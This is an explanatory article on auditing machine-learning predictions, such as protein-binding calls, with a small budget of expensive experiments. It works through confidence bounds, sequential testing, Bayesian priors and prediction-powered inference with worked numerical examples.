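# Auditing model predictions with a small budget of expensive ground-truth experiments

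## What does it mean to audit a model with a few costly experiments?

Machine-learning models now predict many results that otherwise require an experiment, such as whether a molecule will stick to a protein, what shape a protein folds into, or how much product a reaction will yield. A prediction is usually quick to make, but the experiment can take days, so there are soon more predictions than a laboratory could check. Auditing such a model means running the experiment on some of the cases and using the results to estimate how wrong the model is on all of them. Pollsters and factory inspectors have long faced a similar problem, and the basic statistics are the same. The less familiar part is auditing a model that is better at the task than the people checking it.

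### Knowing the definition without knowing the answer

For example, biochemists express how strongly two molecules bind as the dissociation constant, K_D. *How to measure and evaluate binding affinities* (Jarmoskaite, AlSadhan and colleagues, 2020) explains that K_D is the concentration of one molecule at which half of the other is bound, provided that the other is present only in trace amounts. It also equals the rate constant at which the complex falls apart divided by the rate constant at which it forms. A low K_D means tight binding.

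K_D is easy to define, but nobody can tell its value from a drawing of the molecule. Someone has to mix the partners at a series of concentrations, wait until the amount of complex stops changing, and measure how much has formed. For a very tight pair, with a K_D of one picomolar, Jarmoskaite and colleagues calculate that the wait is about 10 hours if the molecules bind as fast as they collide, and about 1,000 hours if they bind a hundred times more slowly.

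Understanding what a property means doesn't always enable a person to label an instance of it. Anyone who knows what a cat is can label a photograph of one, so a person's answer can serve as the ground truth, meaning the true value of the predicted property or the result that people accept as standing for it. People can't label binding or protein structure this way. It is clear enough what it means for an atom to sit at a certain place in a folded protein, but no one can see that place in the sequence of amino acids. People who understand the definition can still say exactly what would make the model wrong and design an experiment that would show the error, but their opinion about a particular molecule is only another prediction.

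That opinion is a useful check as long as people predict better than the model. Suppose instead that a chemist answers 80% of 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, a model answers 95% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 2,300 questions, and the chemist will be wrong on 1,900 of those. They will both give the same wrong answer on another 100. If an auditor treated the chemist's answers as the truth, most of the errors recorded against the model would be the chemist's mistakes.

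Asking a second model doesn't obviously help either. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, had AI agents rank sets of laboratory experiments by outcomes that the agents could not see. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agents' rankings agreed with one another at 0.52 and with the measurements at 0.33. Models that make the same mistake will agree with each other. Experiments are therefore needed to settle the question, at least where the model and its critics disagree or might all be wrong in the same way.

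### Do such models exist?

In an audit, a superhuman predictor is a model that predicts the property more accurately than any human or any method cheaper than the experiment itself. The best current case is probably predicting a hurricane's path, where waiting to see where the storm goes takes the place of the experiment. The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast every six hours, and after the season it measures how far each forecast position lay from the storm's reconstructed track. For the 2025 season, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the mean of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model was slightly more accurate than the official forecast in the Atlantic at 12 to 72 hours ahead. It was also more accurate in the eastern Pacific at 48 to 120 hours. The lead seems to have grown since. Local 10's *The AI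 hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary 2026 figures from a former branch chief at the Center, in which the model is ahead by as much as 30% at five days. The human forecasters also had AI models to draw on, since the Center brought them into its operations in 2025. The model's advantage is limited to the track. On storm intensity, it roughly matched the official forecast in 2026, and an older method that blends and corrects several models did better.

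Hurricane forecasts are also unusually easy to audit, because every forecast can be checked against the actual storm within days, without anyone paying for an experiment. A prediction about a molecule can be checked only if someone tests the molecule.

Comparisons with experts are smaller when only an experiment can settle the matter. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to judge which of two AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, which one can otherwise learn only by building both. On 45 pairs of ideas from language-processing research, their system was right 64.4% of the time (29 pairs), against 48.9% (22 pairs) for the majority vote of five specialists. When they kept only the best specialist on each topic, chosen with hindsight, the human score rose to 60.0% (27 pairs). That is only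 two pairs fewer than the system, so whether it beats the best people remains open.

Some studies have compared people with computer models at predicting how soluble a compound is in water. In 2017, *Can human experts predict solubility better than computers?* reported a virtual tie between the best algorithm and the best human. In 2020, *Improved Prediction of Aqueous Solubility of Novel Compounds* reported that computer models put 62 new compounds into the right one of four solubility classes 79.0% to 91.9% of the time, while four people with training in medicinal chemistry did so 6.5% to 74.2% of the time. Three of the four were doctoral students, so this is weaker evidence about experts than it looks.

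Binding strength is harder to predict. *STORM* (Pandit, Koodli and colleagues, 2026) presents a new model for the task but still describes accurate prediction as challenging. Across the published experiments in chemistry, materials, biology and medicine that Tu and colleagues assembled, the best agent's rankings had an average correlation of only 0.478 with the measured rankings.

### Ten thousand molecules and a hundred assays

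In an example idealised to simplify the arithmetic, a laboratory has one protein and 10,000 molecules. A model predicts, yes or no, whether each molecule binds the protein more tightly than an agreed threshold. The laboratory can afford 100 assays, experiments that each determine the correct answer for one molecule. The example sets the model's accuracy at 95%, which the auditor does not know. It also assumes for now that assays are always right, although real ones can be wrong. Of 100 published binding studies that Jarmoskaite and colleagues surveyed, 70 did not report varying the waiting time to show that binding had stopped changing, and one published K_D for a gene-editing enzyme turned out to be about a thousand times too high.

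The 10,000 molecules are the *pool*, the full set of cases on which the model has made predictions and from which the auditor picks experiments. An audit's result applies to one property on one pool, and it is risky to extend it to others. In one part of their benchmark, Tu and colleagues asked agents to rank battery electrolytes. All thirteen agent set-ups scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on electrical conductivity, but the twelve with a valid score on the range of voltages that solutions from the same series withstand scored between −0.55 and 0.07.

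The *loss* measures how bad a single prediction is. Here it is 0 if the prediction is right and 1 if it is wrong. The *risk* is the average loss over the pool. With this loss, the risk is the error rate, so 500 wrong predictions out of 10,000 give a risk of 5%. The choice of loss can change which forecaster counts as better. Local 10 points out that the DeepMind hurricane forecasts change more from one run to the next than the official ones do, which matters to anyone planning an evacuation. Under a loss that penalized these changes as well as distance error, the human forecasters might do better than DeepMind's model.

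In a *random sample* of 100 molecules, every possible set of 100 is equally likely to be drawn. The auditor assays the sample and uses the share of wrong predictions to estimate the risk. One sample might contain 3 errors and another 8. *Bias* is the difference between the estimate's average over all possible samples and the true risk, and it is zero for a random sample. Suppose instead that the laboratory tests only molecules already on its shelf, and the model errs on just 2% of those because it trained on similar ones. The estimates will then centre on 2%, three percentage points below the true risk, and testing more molecules from the shelf will not correct this.

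*Variance* measures how much the estimate varies from draw to draw, as the average squared distance from its mean. For an error rate p and n random assays, it is p(1 − p)/n, ignoring a tiny correction for the finite pool. With p = 0.05 and n = 100, this gives 0.05 × 0.95/100 = 0.000475. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance and is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the error rate. Here it is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. An auditor who does not know p has to use the sample's error rate instead.

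A *confidence interval* is a range that the auditor computes from the sample, using a method that captures the true risk in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95%. If 5 of the 100 predictions prove wrong, a standard method gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. The 95% is how often the method captures the true risk, not the share of molecules the model predicts correctly. To *certify* the model is to state, at a given confidence level, that its error rate or another error measure is below a given bound on a given set of cases.

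*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a cheap checking program flags 500 of the molecules as doubtful. If the model got exactly those 500 wrong, the correlation between flags and errors is 1. If the program flags molecules at random, it will catch about 25 of the errors, and the correlation is about 0. If it catches 250 of them, the correlation is about 0.47.

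### What the auditor wants to know

People ask for an audit with different questions in mind, and 100 assays go much further on some of them than on others.

The simplest audit estimates the model's overall error rate. Testing a random sample of predictions measures this without any assumption about how the model works, and 100 assays are enough for a rough but usable estimate.

Often, though, the laboratory uses the model only to learn something about the world, such as what share of the 10,000 molecules bind. The error rate alone is not enough to determine that share. Suppose the model predicts binding for 2,000 molecules and makes 500 errors. The true share is 15% if all the errors are false alarms, 25% if they are all missed binders, and 20%, as the model predicts, if they are split evenly between the two. In an extreme case, 500 molecules bind and the model predicts that none do. It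 is right on 95% of the molecules, but it puts the share of binders at zero when the true share is 5%.

Here the assays have to estimate the net correction, which is the number of missed binders minus the number of false alarms. With a good model, this takes fewer assays than estimating the share of binders directly to the same precision. If 20% of the pool binds and the model has as many missed binders as false alarms, 100 random assays alone would estimate the share with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Using the same assays to correct the model's predictions reduces the standard error to a little over 2 points.

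An auditor may also want to know that none of the predictions is disastrously wrong. Suppose that blocking this protein disturbs the heartbeat, so the laboratory wants molecules that don't bind to it. Of the model's 500 errors, 490 are borderline cases that matter little, and 10 are strong binders that the model predicts are harmless. A random sample of 100 predictions has about a 90% chance of missing all 10. The auditor would then correctly report an error rate near 5% without having found any of the dangerous errors.

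Assigning a loss of 1,000 instead of 1 to each dangerous error raises the true risk from 0.05 to about 1.05. But nine samples in ten will still give an estimate near 0.05, because the average now depends mostly on ten molecules that the sample rarely contains. Real errors can be skewed in the same way, though less severely. Cangialosi and colleagues note that the average error of official hurricane track forecasts exceeds the median at every lead time, because a few forecasts, such as those for the storm Philippe in 2023, were much further off than the rest.

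If the pool held a single dangerous error, the laboratory would have to assay 9,500 of the 10,000 molecules at random for a 95% chance of finding it. With 100 assays, the chance is 1%. Anyone who wants a high chance of finding such an error on a small budget needs a reason to think they know where the model's worst errors would be.

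## What can a plain random sample of experiments establish?

Suppose the laboratory assays 100 random molecules and finds 5 wrong predictions, for an estimated error rate of 5%. A quick 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.7% to 9.3%. This shortcut assumes that estimates spread symmetrically around the true rate, but they don't when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, wrongly implying certainty. The auditor can avoid both problems by calculating the interval from exact probabilities.

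### The exact bound

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding exactly k errors in n random assays is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k molecules from n. This is the binomial distribution. To get an interval, the auditor looks for the values of p that fit the result. If p were 11.3%, a sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 5 errors or fewer, so the auditor rules out anything higher. If p were 1.6%, the chance of 5 errors or more would also be 2.5%, so anything lower goes too. What remains, 1.6% to 11.3%, is the *Clopper-Pearson interval*. Whatever the true rate is, intervals built this way contain it in at least 95% of repeated samples.

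Someone who wants to certify the model needs only an upper bound on its error rate, and can put the whole 5% risk of a mistake on that side. With 5 errors in 100 assays, the upper bound then drops to 10.2%, which is still slightly too high to certify an error rate below 10%. The auditor would need to see 4 or fewer errors, and a model that is right on 95% of the pool has only a 44% chance of making so few.

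The upper bound is easiest to calculate when the sample contains no errors. If the model's error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n tests is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05. For n = 100, the bound is 2.95%. The *rule of three* approximates it as about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

The same equation gives the number of assays needed for a chosen bound. Certifying an error rate below 1% takes 299 assays without an error, and certifying one below 0.1% takes 2,995. Each error that turns up raises the price:

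| Errors found | 95% upper bound from 100 assays | Assays needed to certify below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.66% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.16% | 628 |
| 5 | 10.2% | 1,049 |

A model's true error rate also has to be well below the bound for the model to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 assays is only 22%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

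### Why the size of the pool hardly matters

None of these formulas includes the number of molecules in the pool, because the chance that a randomly drawn molecule is an error depends on the share of errors, not on the pool's size. The binomial formula does assume that the auditor could draw the same molecule twice. Correcting for this, 100 error-free assays from a pool of 10,000 give an upper bound of 2.93% instead of 2.95%. The correction only becomes noticeable when the auditor tests a large part of the pool. In a pool of 200, 100 error-free assays give an upper bound of 4 errors, or 2%.

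The pool's size does matter when the auditor cares about the number of errors rather than the error rate. A bound of 2.95% allows about 295 wrong predictions in a pool of 10,000 and about 295,000 in a pool of ten million. Size also matters when the auditor is looking for a single disastrous error, such as the one dangerous molecule that would take 9,500 assays to find.

### Proving that the model beats an expert

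Showing that a model is better than a human expert usually takes more experiments than measuring the model alone, because the difference in accuracy between two good predictors is small. Having both answer the same questions helps. Suppose that only the model is right on 5% of molecules, only the expert is right on 2%, and both are wrong on 3%. The model is then 95% accurate and the expert 92%.

Each molecule scores +1 if only the model is right, −1 if only the expert is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, which is the model's lead. The variance of one score is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691, so the standard error after n assays is √(0.0691/n). By the usual test, an observed lead is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to detect the model's lead 80% of the time (*80% power*), the true lead has to be about 2.8 standard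 errors. This gives n = (2.8/0.03)² × 0.0691, or about 600 assays. If the model and the expert were tested on separate random samples, each would need about 1,060.

With 100 assays, the expected score is 5 molecules to 2. Two equally good predictors that differed on seven molecules would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time, so the score is little evidence that one is better. Wen and colleagues reported a two-pair lead over the best specialists on 45 pairs of research ideas, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

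If the expert's opinions cost much less than assays, the laboratory could compare the expert with the model more cheaply by asking the expert about 600 random molecules and assaying only the 42 or so on which the two disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so an assay can't separate them. This method would show which of them is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is.

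### When a few losses are very large

All the bounds so far assume that each loss is 0 or 1. Sample averages are much less reliable when a few losses are huge. With the ten dangerous molecules and their loss of 1,000 each, the true risk was about 1.05. Nine samples in ten miss all ten molecules, and in a typical one of these, the usual 95% interval (the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.09. The interval would therefore contain the true risk only about one time in ten. The auditor would get no warning, because the standard error is estimated from the same sample, which doesn't include the huge losses.

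Counting the dangerous errors separately gives a valid bound. If none appear in 100 assays, then with 95% confidence they make up at most 2.95% of the pool and add at most 1,000 × 0.0295 = 29.5 to the average loss. This bound is almost 30 times too high, and it requires a known limit on the loss from a single error. Without such a limit, a random sample can't bound the average loss, since one untested molecule could have a loss large enough to exceed all the others combined.

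### Stopping early

The bounds above aren't safe to use if the auditor stops once the answer is clear, as anyone paying for every assay will want to do. To certify an error rate below 5%, the auditor needs no errors in 59 assays, at most 1 in 93, or at most 2 in 124. Each of these rules, used alone, passes a model with a true error rate of 5% no more than 5% of the time. But if the auditor starts with 59 assays, extends to 93 if the model fails, and then to 124 if it fails again, the chance of wrongly passing that model rises to 9.3%. If the auditor kept extending the test indefinitely, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

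The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the *sequential probability ratio test*. The auditor picks an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and an unacceptable one, say 10%. After every assay, the auditor divides the probability of the results so far if the error rate were 5% by their probability if it were 10%. The ratio starts at 1. A correct prediction multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and an error multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, so one error cancels about 13 correct predictions. The model passes if the ratio climbs to 20 and fails if it falls to 0.2.

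If the true error rate is 10% or worse, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks it. A model with a 5% error rate has at most a 1 in 5 chance of failing. The model can pass after 56 correct predictions in a row, or fail after 3 errors in the first 11 assays. On average, the test takes about 140 assays for a model with a 5% error rate and about 80 for one with a 10% error rate. A test with a fixed sample size and the same limits on wrongly passing or failing a model needs about 180 assays for either model.

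Being able to check results as they come in requires a stricter passing threshold. After 100 assays, Wald's test passes a model with at most 3 errors, whereas a test that fixed the number of assays at 100 in advance could allow 4.

Confidence sequences extend the idea from two error rates to all of them. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each assay, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. In one simple version, the auditor drops a candidate rate p as soon as the binomial probability of getting exactly the observed number of errors in n assays, if the true rate were p, falls below 1/(20(n + 1)). An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 guarantees at most a 5% chance of ever dropping the true rate. Such results are called *anytime-valid* because they hold even if the auditor stops early for any reason or continues when more money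 becomes available.

After 5 errors in 100 assays, this version gives an interval of 0.7% to 16.0%, compared with 1.6% to 11.3% for Clopper-Pearson. More refined versions can give narrower intervals, but a laboratory that knows it will run exactly 100 assays is still better off with the fixed-sample-size interval.

### When errors must be extremely rare

Under the rule of three, making the bound ten times stricter takes ten times as many error-free tests. Engineers ran into this problem with software whose failure could kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. A system right at that limit would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so an engineer testing one copy would wait about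 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For a program whose failure rate they had data on, the trend reached the target rate only after 23 bugs had been fixed, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write several versions and use the majority's output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But an experiment with 27 versions of one program found far more shared failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as the original problem.

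There is an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Molecular prediction is close to the opposite case. The model may make a prediction in a moment, but nobody knows whether it is right until the assay is done.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result in a different way. They assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate, and they gave every possible rate equal weight before testing. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and establishing an even chance of surviving a billion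 hours would take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

Systems this reliable may well exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were by running very many of them, and that reliability would have been hard to show beforehand.

The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the zero-error formula above to the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers,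 showing it with 80% power would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet.

The failure-free distance is much shorter for more common events. Kalra and Paddock put it at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Similarly, for the molecules, a laboratory with a large budget could certify an error rate of 1%, but certifying one in a million would take about 3 million error-free assays.

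### Can earlier evidence reduce the count?

These calculations assume that nobody knows anything about the system before testing begins. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) objects that nobody would put a car on the road knowing so little about it. Developers have already run simulations, and they may have checked a simple emergency-stop system by conventional methods. Bayesian statistics can combine this earlier evidence with the test results. "95% confidence" then means a 95% probability that the claim is true, given all the evidence and what the auditor believed beforehand.

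The danger is that the auditor has to state those prior beliefs in full, and with few or no failures in the data, an arbitrary detail in them can decide the answer. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The auditor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some target ε, together with the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, then searches all the prior beliefs that fit these statements and uses the least favourable one. If n tests produce no failures, the probability that the failure rate is no higher than a less demanding bound p is at least

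θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the laboratory wants 95% confidence that its model errs on at most 1% of molecules, and it is already 90% sure that the error rate is 0.1% or less. Under the formula, it needs 83 error-free assays, which fits the budget, instead of the 299 needed without prior evidence. If the laboratory is only 50% sure, it needs 326. The comparison with 299 is rough because the two kinds of confidence differ, but a weak prior clearly does little to reduce the number of assays.

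For cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the conference version of the same work, reports a drop from 275 million death-free miles to 69 million. This drop corresponds, by the formula above, to being 90% sure beforehand that the car is about a hundred times safer than human drivers.

The advantage can disappear once the data include a failure. If the laboratory finds one error and takes one error in 10,000 as the lowest plausible rate, the least favourable prior belief is now that a good model would almost never err. The error is then strong evidence against the model being good, and the laboratory needs 539 assays, more than the 473 in the table. The same effect appears on a larger scale in the conference paper, where the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives when the data included 43 deaths.

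The method also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that one test's result does not affect another's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the tests must use the same version of the software. A laboratory that retrains its model after 60 assays therefore can't simply pool their results with those of the next 40.

The laboratory also needs to record which way each prediction was wrong, which adds no cost. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that failure logs that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

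The main difficulty is justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini worked through a case in which an observer watches a program run for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer had to start with a prior probability of about 46% or more for almost the same claim. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, one of the researchers behind the conservative method also accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

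A car maker can at least point to a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately. A model that predicts binding may have nothing comparable, so the remaining evidence is its developer's record with similar models. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this kind of evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. But a success here means a model with an error rate of 0.1% or less, and confirming that by random sampling alone would have taken 2,995 error-free assays per model, or about 24,000 for all eight.

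## How does prediction-powered inference combine a few experiments with many predictions?

An estimate from a plain random sample uses only the molecules that the laboratory assays. To estimate what share of its 10,000 molecules bind, the laboratory can also use the model's predictions for the 9,900 it didn't assay, as long as it uses the assay results to correct them. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a method for making this correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and gave it a general form, although its simplest version dates from the 1970s.

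### Building the estimate

Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 molecules bind, and that the model misclassifies 5% of the binders and 5% of the non-binders. It misses 100 binders and labels 400 non-binders as binders, so it predicts 2,300 binders, or 23%, when the true share is 20%.

The laboratory assays 100 random molecules and happens to find 26 binders. It would estimate the share of binders at 26% from the assays alone. The model predicted 28 binders among these 100 molecules because it classified one binder as a non-binder and three non-binders as binders.

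To get the PPI estimate, the laboratory starts with the average prediction over the 9,900 untested molecules. The model predicts that 2,272 of them bind, which is 22.9%. The laboratory then subtracts the prediction from the truth for each tested molecule, which gives +1 for a missed binder, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct prediction. The average over the 100 tested molecules is (1 − 3)/100, or −2 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the *rectifier*. Adding it to 22.9% gives 20.9%, which is much closer to the truth than 26%.

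In symbols, with n tested and N untested molecules, Y for the truth (1 if the molecule binds, 0 if not) and f for the prediction, the estimate is

(average of f over the N untested) + (average of Y − f over the n tested).

The correction works well here because the unlucky draw contained too many binders and also too many predicted binders. Most of the sampling error cancels when the laboratory subtracts one from the other.

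The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. When the tested molecules are chosen at random, their average prediction differs from that of the untested ones only by chance. Predictions enter the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so on average they cancel, leaving the true binding rate. If a useless model predicted that every molecule binds, the average prediction would be 100% and the rectifier would be 26% − 100% = −74%. The estimate would be 100% − 74% = 26%, the same as from the assays alone.

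A bad model can still make the estimate less precise. If the molecules are independent draws from some large population, the variance of the estimate is

σ²(Y − f)/n + σ²(f)/N,

where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets. In the example, Y − f is +1 for 1% of molecules, −1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491. The predictions have a variance of 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177. The total is 0.0491/100 + 0.177/9,900, or about 0.00051, and the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. The assays alone would give 4 points. Nearly all of the remaining variance comes from the 100 assays, so predictions for another million molecules would hardly help.

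If a model is wrong about every molecule, Y − f is +1 for each binder and −1 for each non-binder. The variance of Y − f is then 0.64 and the standard error is 8 points, so the laboratory would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the predictions.

### How much weight to give the predictions

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by adding a tuning weight, λ. Their estimate is

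(average of Y over the tested) + λ × (average of f over the untested − average of f over the tested).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original PPI estimate, and λ = 0 gives the plain average of the assays. In the example, the predicted share of binders is 28% among the tested molecules and 22.9% among the untested ones. This gap suggests that the sample contains too many binders, and λ sets how much of the gap to subtract from the assay average.

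The best λ depends on the *covariance* of truth and prediction, written Cov(Y, f), which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The variance of the estimate is

σ²(Y)/n + λ² σ²(f) (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ Cov(Y, f)/n.

This is a quadratic in λ, and it reaches its minimum at

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [σ²(f) (1 + n/N)].

Putting this value back in gives a variance of

(σ²(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(N + n)),

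where ρ is the correlation between prediction and truth, Cov(Y, f) divided by the two standard deviations. Without predictions, the variance would be σ²(Y)/n. The *effective sample size*, the number of plain random assays that would be equally precise, is therefore

n / (1 − ρ² N/(N + n)).

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) point out in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that for yes-or-no predictions, ρ can be calculated from the share of cases that are positive and the model's accuracy on the positives and on the negatives. In the example, 20% of molecules are binders, the model predicts that 23% are, and 19% are binders that it predicts correctly. The covariance is therefore 0.19 − 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.144, and ρ² is 0.144²/(0.16 × 0.177), or about 0.73. With the predictions, the 100 assays give as precise an estimate as about 363 assays would alone, and the standard error falls from 0.040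 to 0.021.

The best λ here is about 0.80. Of the molecules that the model predicts will bind, 83% do, compared with 1.3% of the others, so each extra predicted binder in the sample means about 0.8 more real binders on average. Chen and colleagues note that when outcomes and predictions are both yes or no, no other unbiased method using the same predictions can be more precise than PPI++ in large samples. If the model gave probabilities instead, a more flexible correction might do better.

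High accuracy does not guarantee a large gain, because ρ also depends on how common binders are. If the error rates stay at 5% but only 10% of the pool are binders, 100 assays count as about 250. If only 1% are binders, 100 assays count as only 117, because false alarms outnumber real binders about five to one.

### A trial on protein data

After building a protein, a cell often attaches chemical groups to it. In their main biological example, Angelopoulos and colleagues looked at whether these modifications occur more often in *intrinsically disordered regions*, the stretches of a protein that don't fold into a stable structure. An earlier study had used structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold to decide which regions were disordered, and had treated those predictions as correct.

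Angelopoulos and colleagues took 10,803 protein positions from that study for which they had trusted labels. In each of 100 trials, they revealed the labels of a random set of positions and used AlphaFold's predictions for the rest. They estimated the share of disordered positions separately for modified and unmodified positions, then combined the two shares into an odds ratio. An odds ratio above 1 means modified positions are more often disordered.

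The odds ratio based on AlphaFold's predictions alone was much too high, and its confidence interval was far too narrow. The labels alone gave valid intervals, but these were often so wide that they included 1. Showing that the odds ratio was above 1 took 316 labels with PPI and 799 without the predictions.

The savings varied across the other examples. Determining whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labels instead of 449, but a question about gene activity in yeast took 764 instead of 900. The trials were also favourable in one respect, because the researchers already had all the labels and could choose the labelled cases at random.

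### An old method under a new name

Survey statisticians have long had a similar problem, since they may have tax records for every household in a country but interviews with only a few. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI estimate of a mean is identical to the *difference estimator* that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI++ has the same form as the *generalized regression estimator*, in which λ is the slope of a regression of truth on prediction. Mozer complains that the machine-learning literature has not fully acknowledged this, though the original PPI paper does identify its estimate of the mean as the difference estimator.

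The survey version is slightly more precise for the molecules because it treats the pool as fixed, so the only randomness is in which molecules the laboratory draws. The variance of the difference estimator is then the variance of Y − f divided by n, multiplied by the untested share of the pool. This lowers the standard error for λ = 1 from 2.3 points to 2.2. The larger figure applies if the laboratory treats its 10,000 molecules as a sample from a wider collection and wants to estimate the share of binders in that collection.

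Medical statisticians reached the same formula through studies in which some patients' outcomes are missing. In *augmented inverse-probability weighting*, they start with a prediction for every patient. For each patient whose outcome they know, they add the prediction's error, divided by the probability of observing that outcome. A patient who had a 1 in 100 chance of being observed therefore represents 100 patients. If every case has the same chance of being observed, this is PPI++ with λ = 1/(1 + n/N), which is 0.99 in the example. The formula also works with unequal chances, and auditors use this when they choose experiments by active testing.

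PPI's main addition is that it works for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients as well as averages. The procedures Angelopoulos and colleagues give require no knowledge of how the model works.

### What the result certifies

PPI produces a confidence interval for a real-world quantity, such as the share of molecules that bind. The rectifier also estimates the model's average signed error, which is negative when the model predicts too many binders overall and positive when it predicts too few. With one missed binder and three false alarms in 100 assays, this estimate is −2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +2. The interval includes zero, so the laboratory can't yet tell whether the model predicts too many binders or too few.

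Missed binders and false alarms cancel out in the signed error, so the laboratory has to count both to estimate the risk, or error rate. With 4 errors in 100 assays, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.1% to 9.9%, and the other 9,900 predictions do not narrow it. To narrow it with prediction-powered inference, the laboratory would need a separate guess at which predictions are wrong, such as a proxy score from a cheap checker.

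PPI does not show whether an individual prediction is correct either. In the example, 400 of the 2,300 predicted binders don't bind, so a chemist who picks a predicted binder at random has a 17% chance of picking a false alarm, however precisely the laboratory knows the overall share.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) warns against taking a narrow interval as evidence that the model is accurate. In the extreme case, a model is wrong about every molecule, so its correlation with the truth is −1, ρ² = 1, and the best λ is about −1. PPI++ then in effect reverses every prediction, and the laboratory can estimate the share of binders as precisely with 100 assays as it could with 10,000 assays alone.

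The certified average may also fail to hold for parts of the pool. Suppose the pool consists of two chemical families of 5,000 molecules, each with 20% binders. The model predicts 20% in one family and 26% in the other. Over the whole pool it predicts 23%, and the rectifier is about −3 points. If the laboratory applies that single correction to both families, it will estimate 17% and 23%, and report a 6-point difference that doesn't exist. Mozer shows that more assays don't reduce this bias. The laboratory can remove it by using a separate rectifier for each family, but each will then be estimated from only about 50 assays.

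### When the tested cases are not comparable

The estimate is unbiased because the tested molecules are a random sample. If the laboratory instead tests only molecules it has in stock, and the model overpredicts by 1 percentage point on those rather than the 3 points it overpredicts overall, the rectifier will be about −1 and the estimate will centre on 22% instead of 20%.

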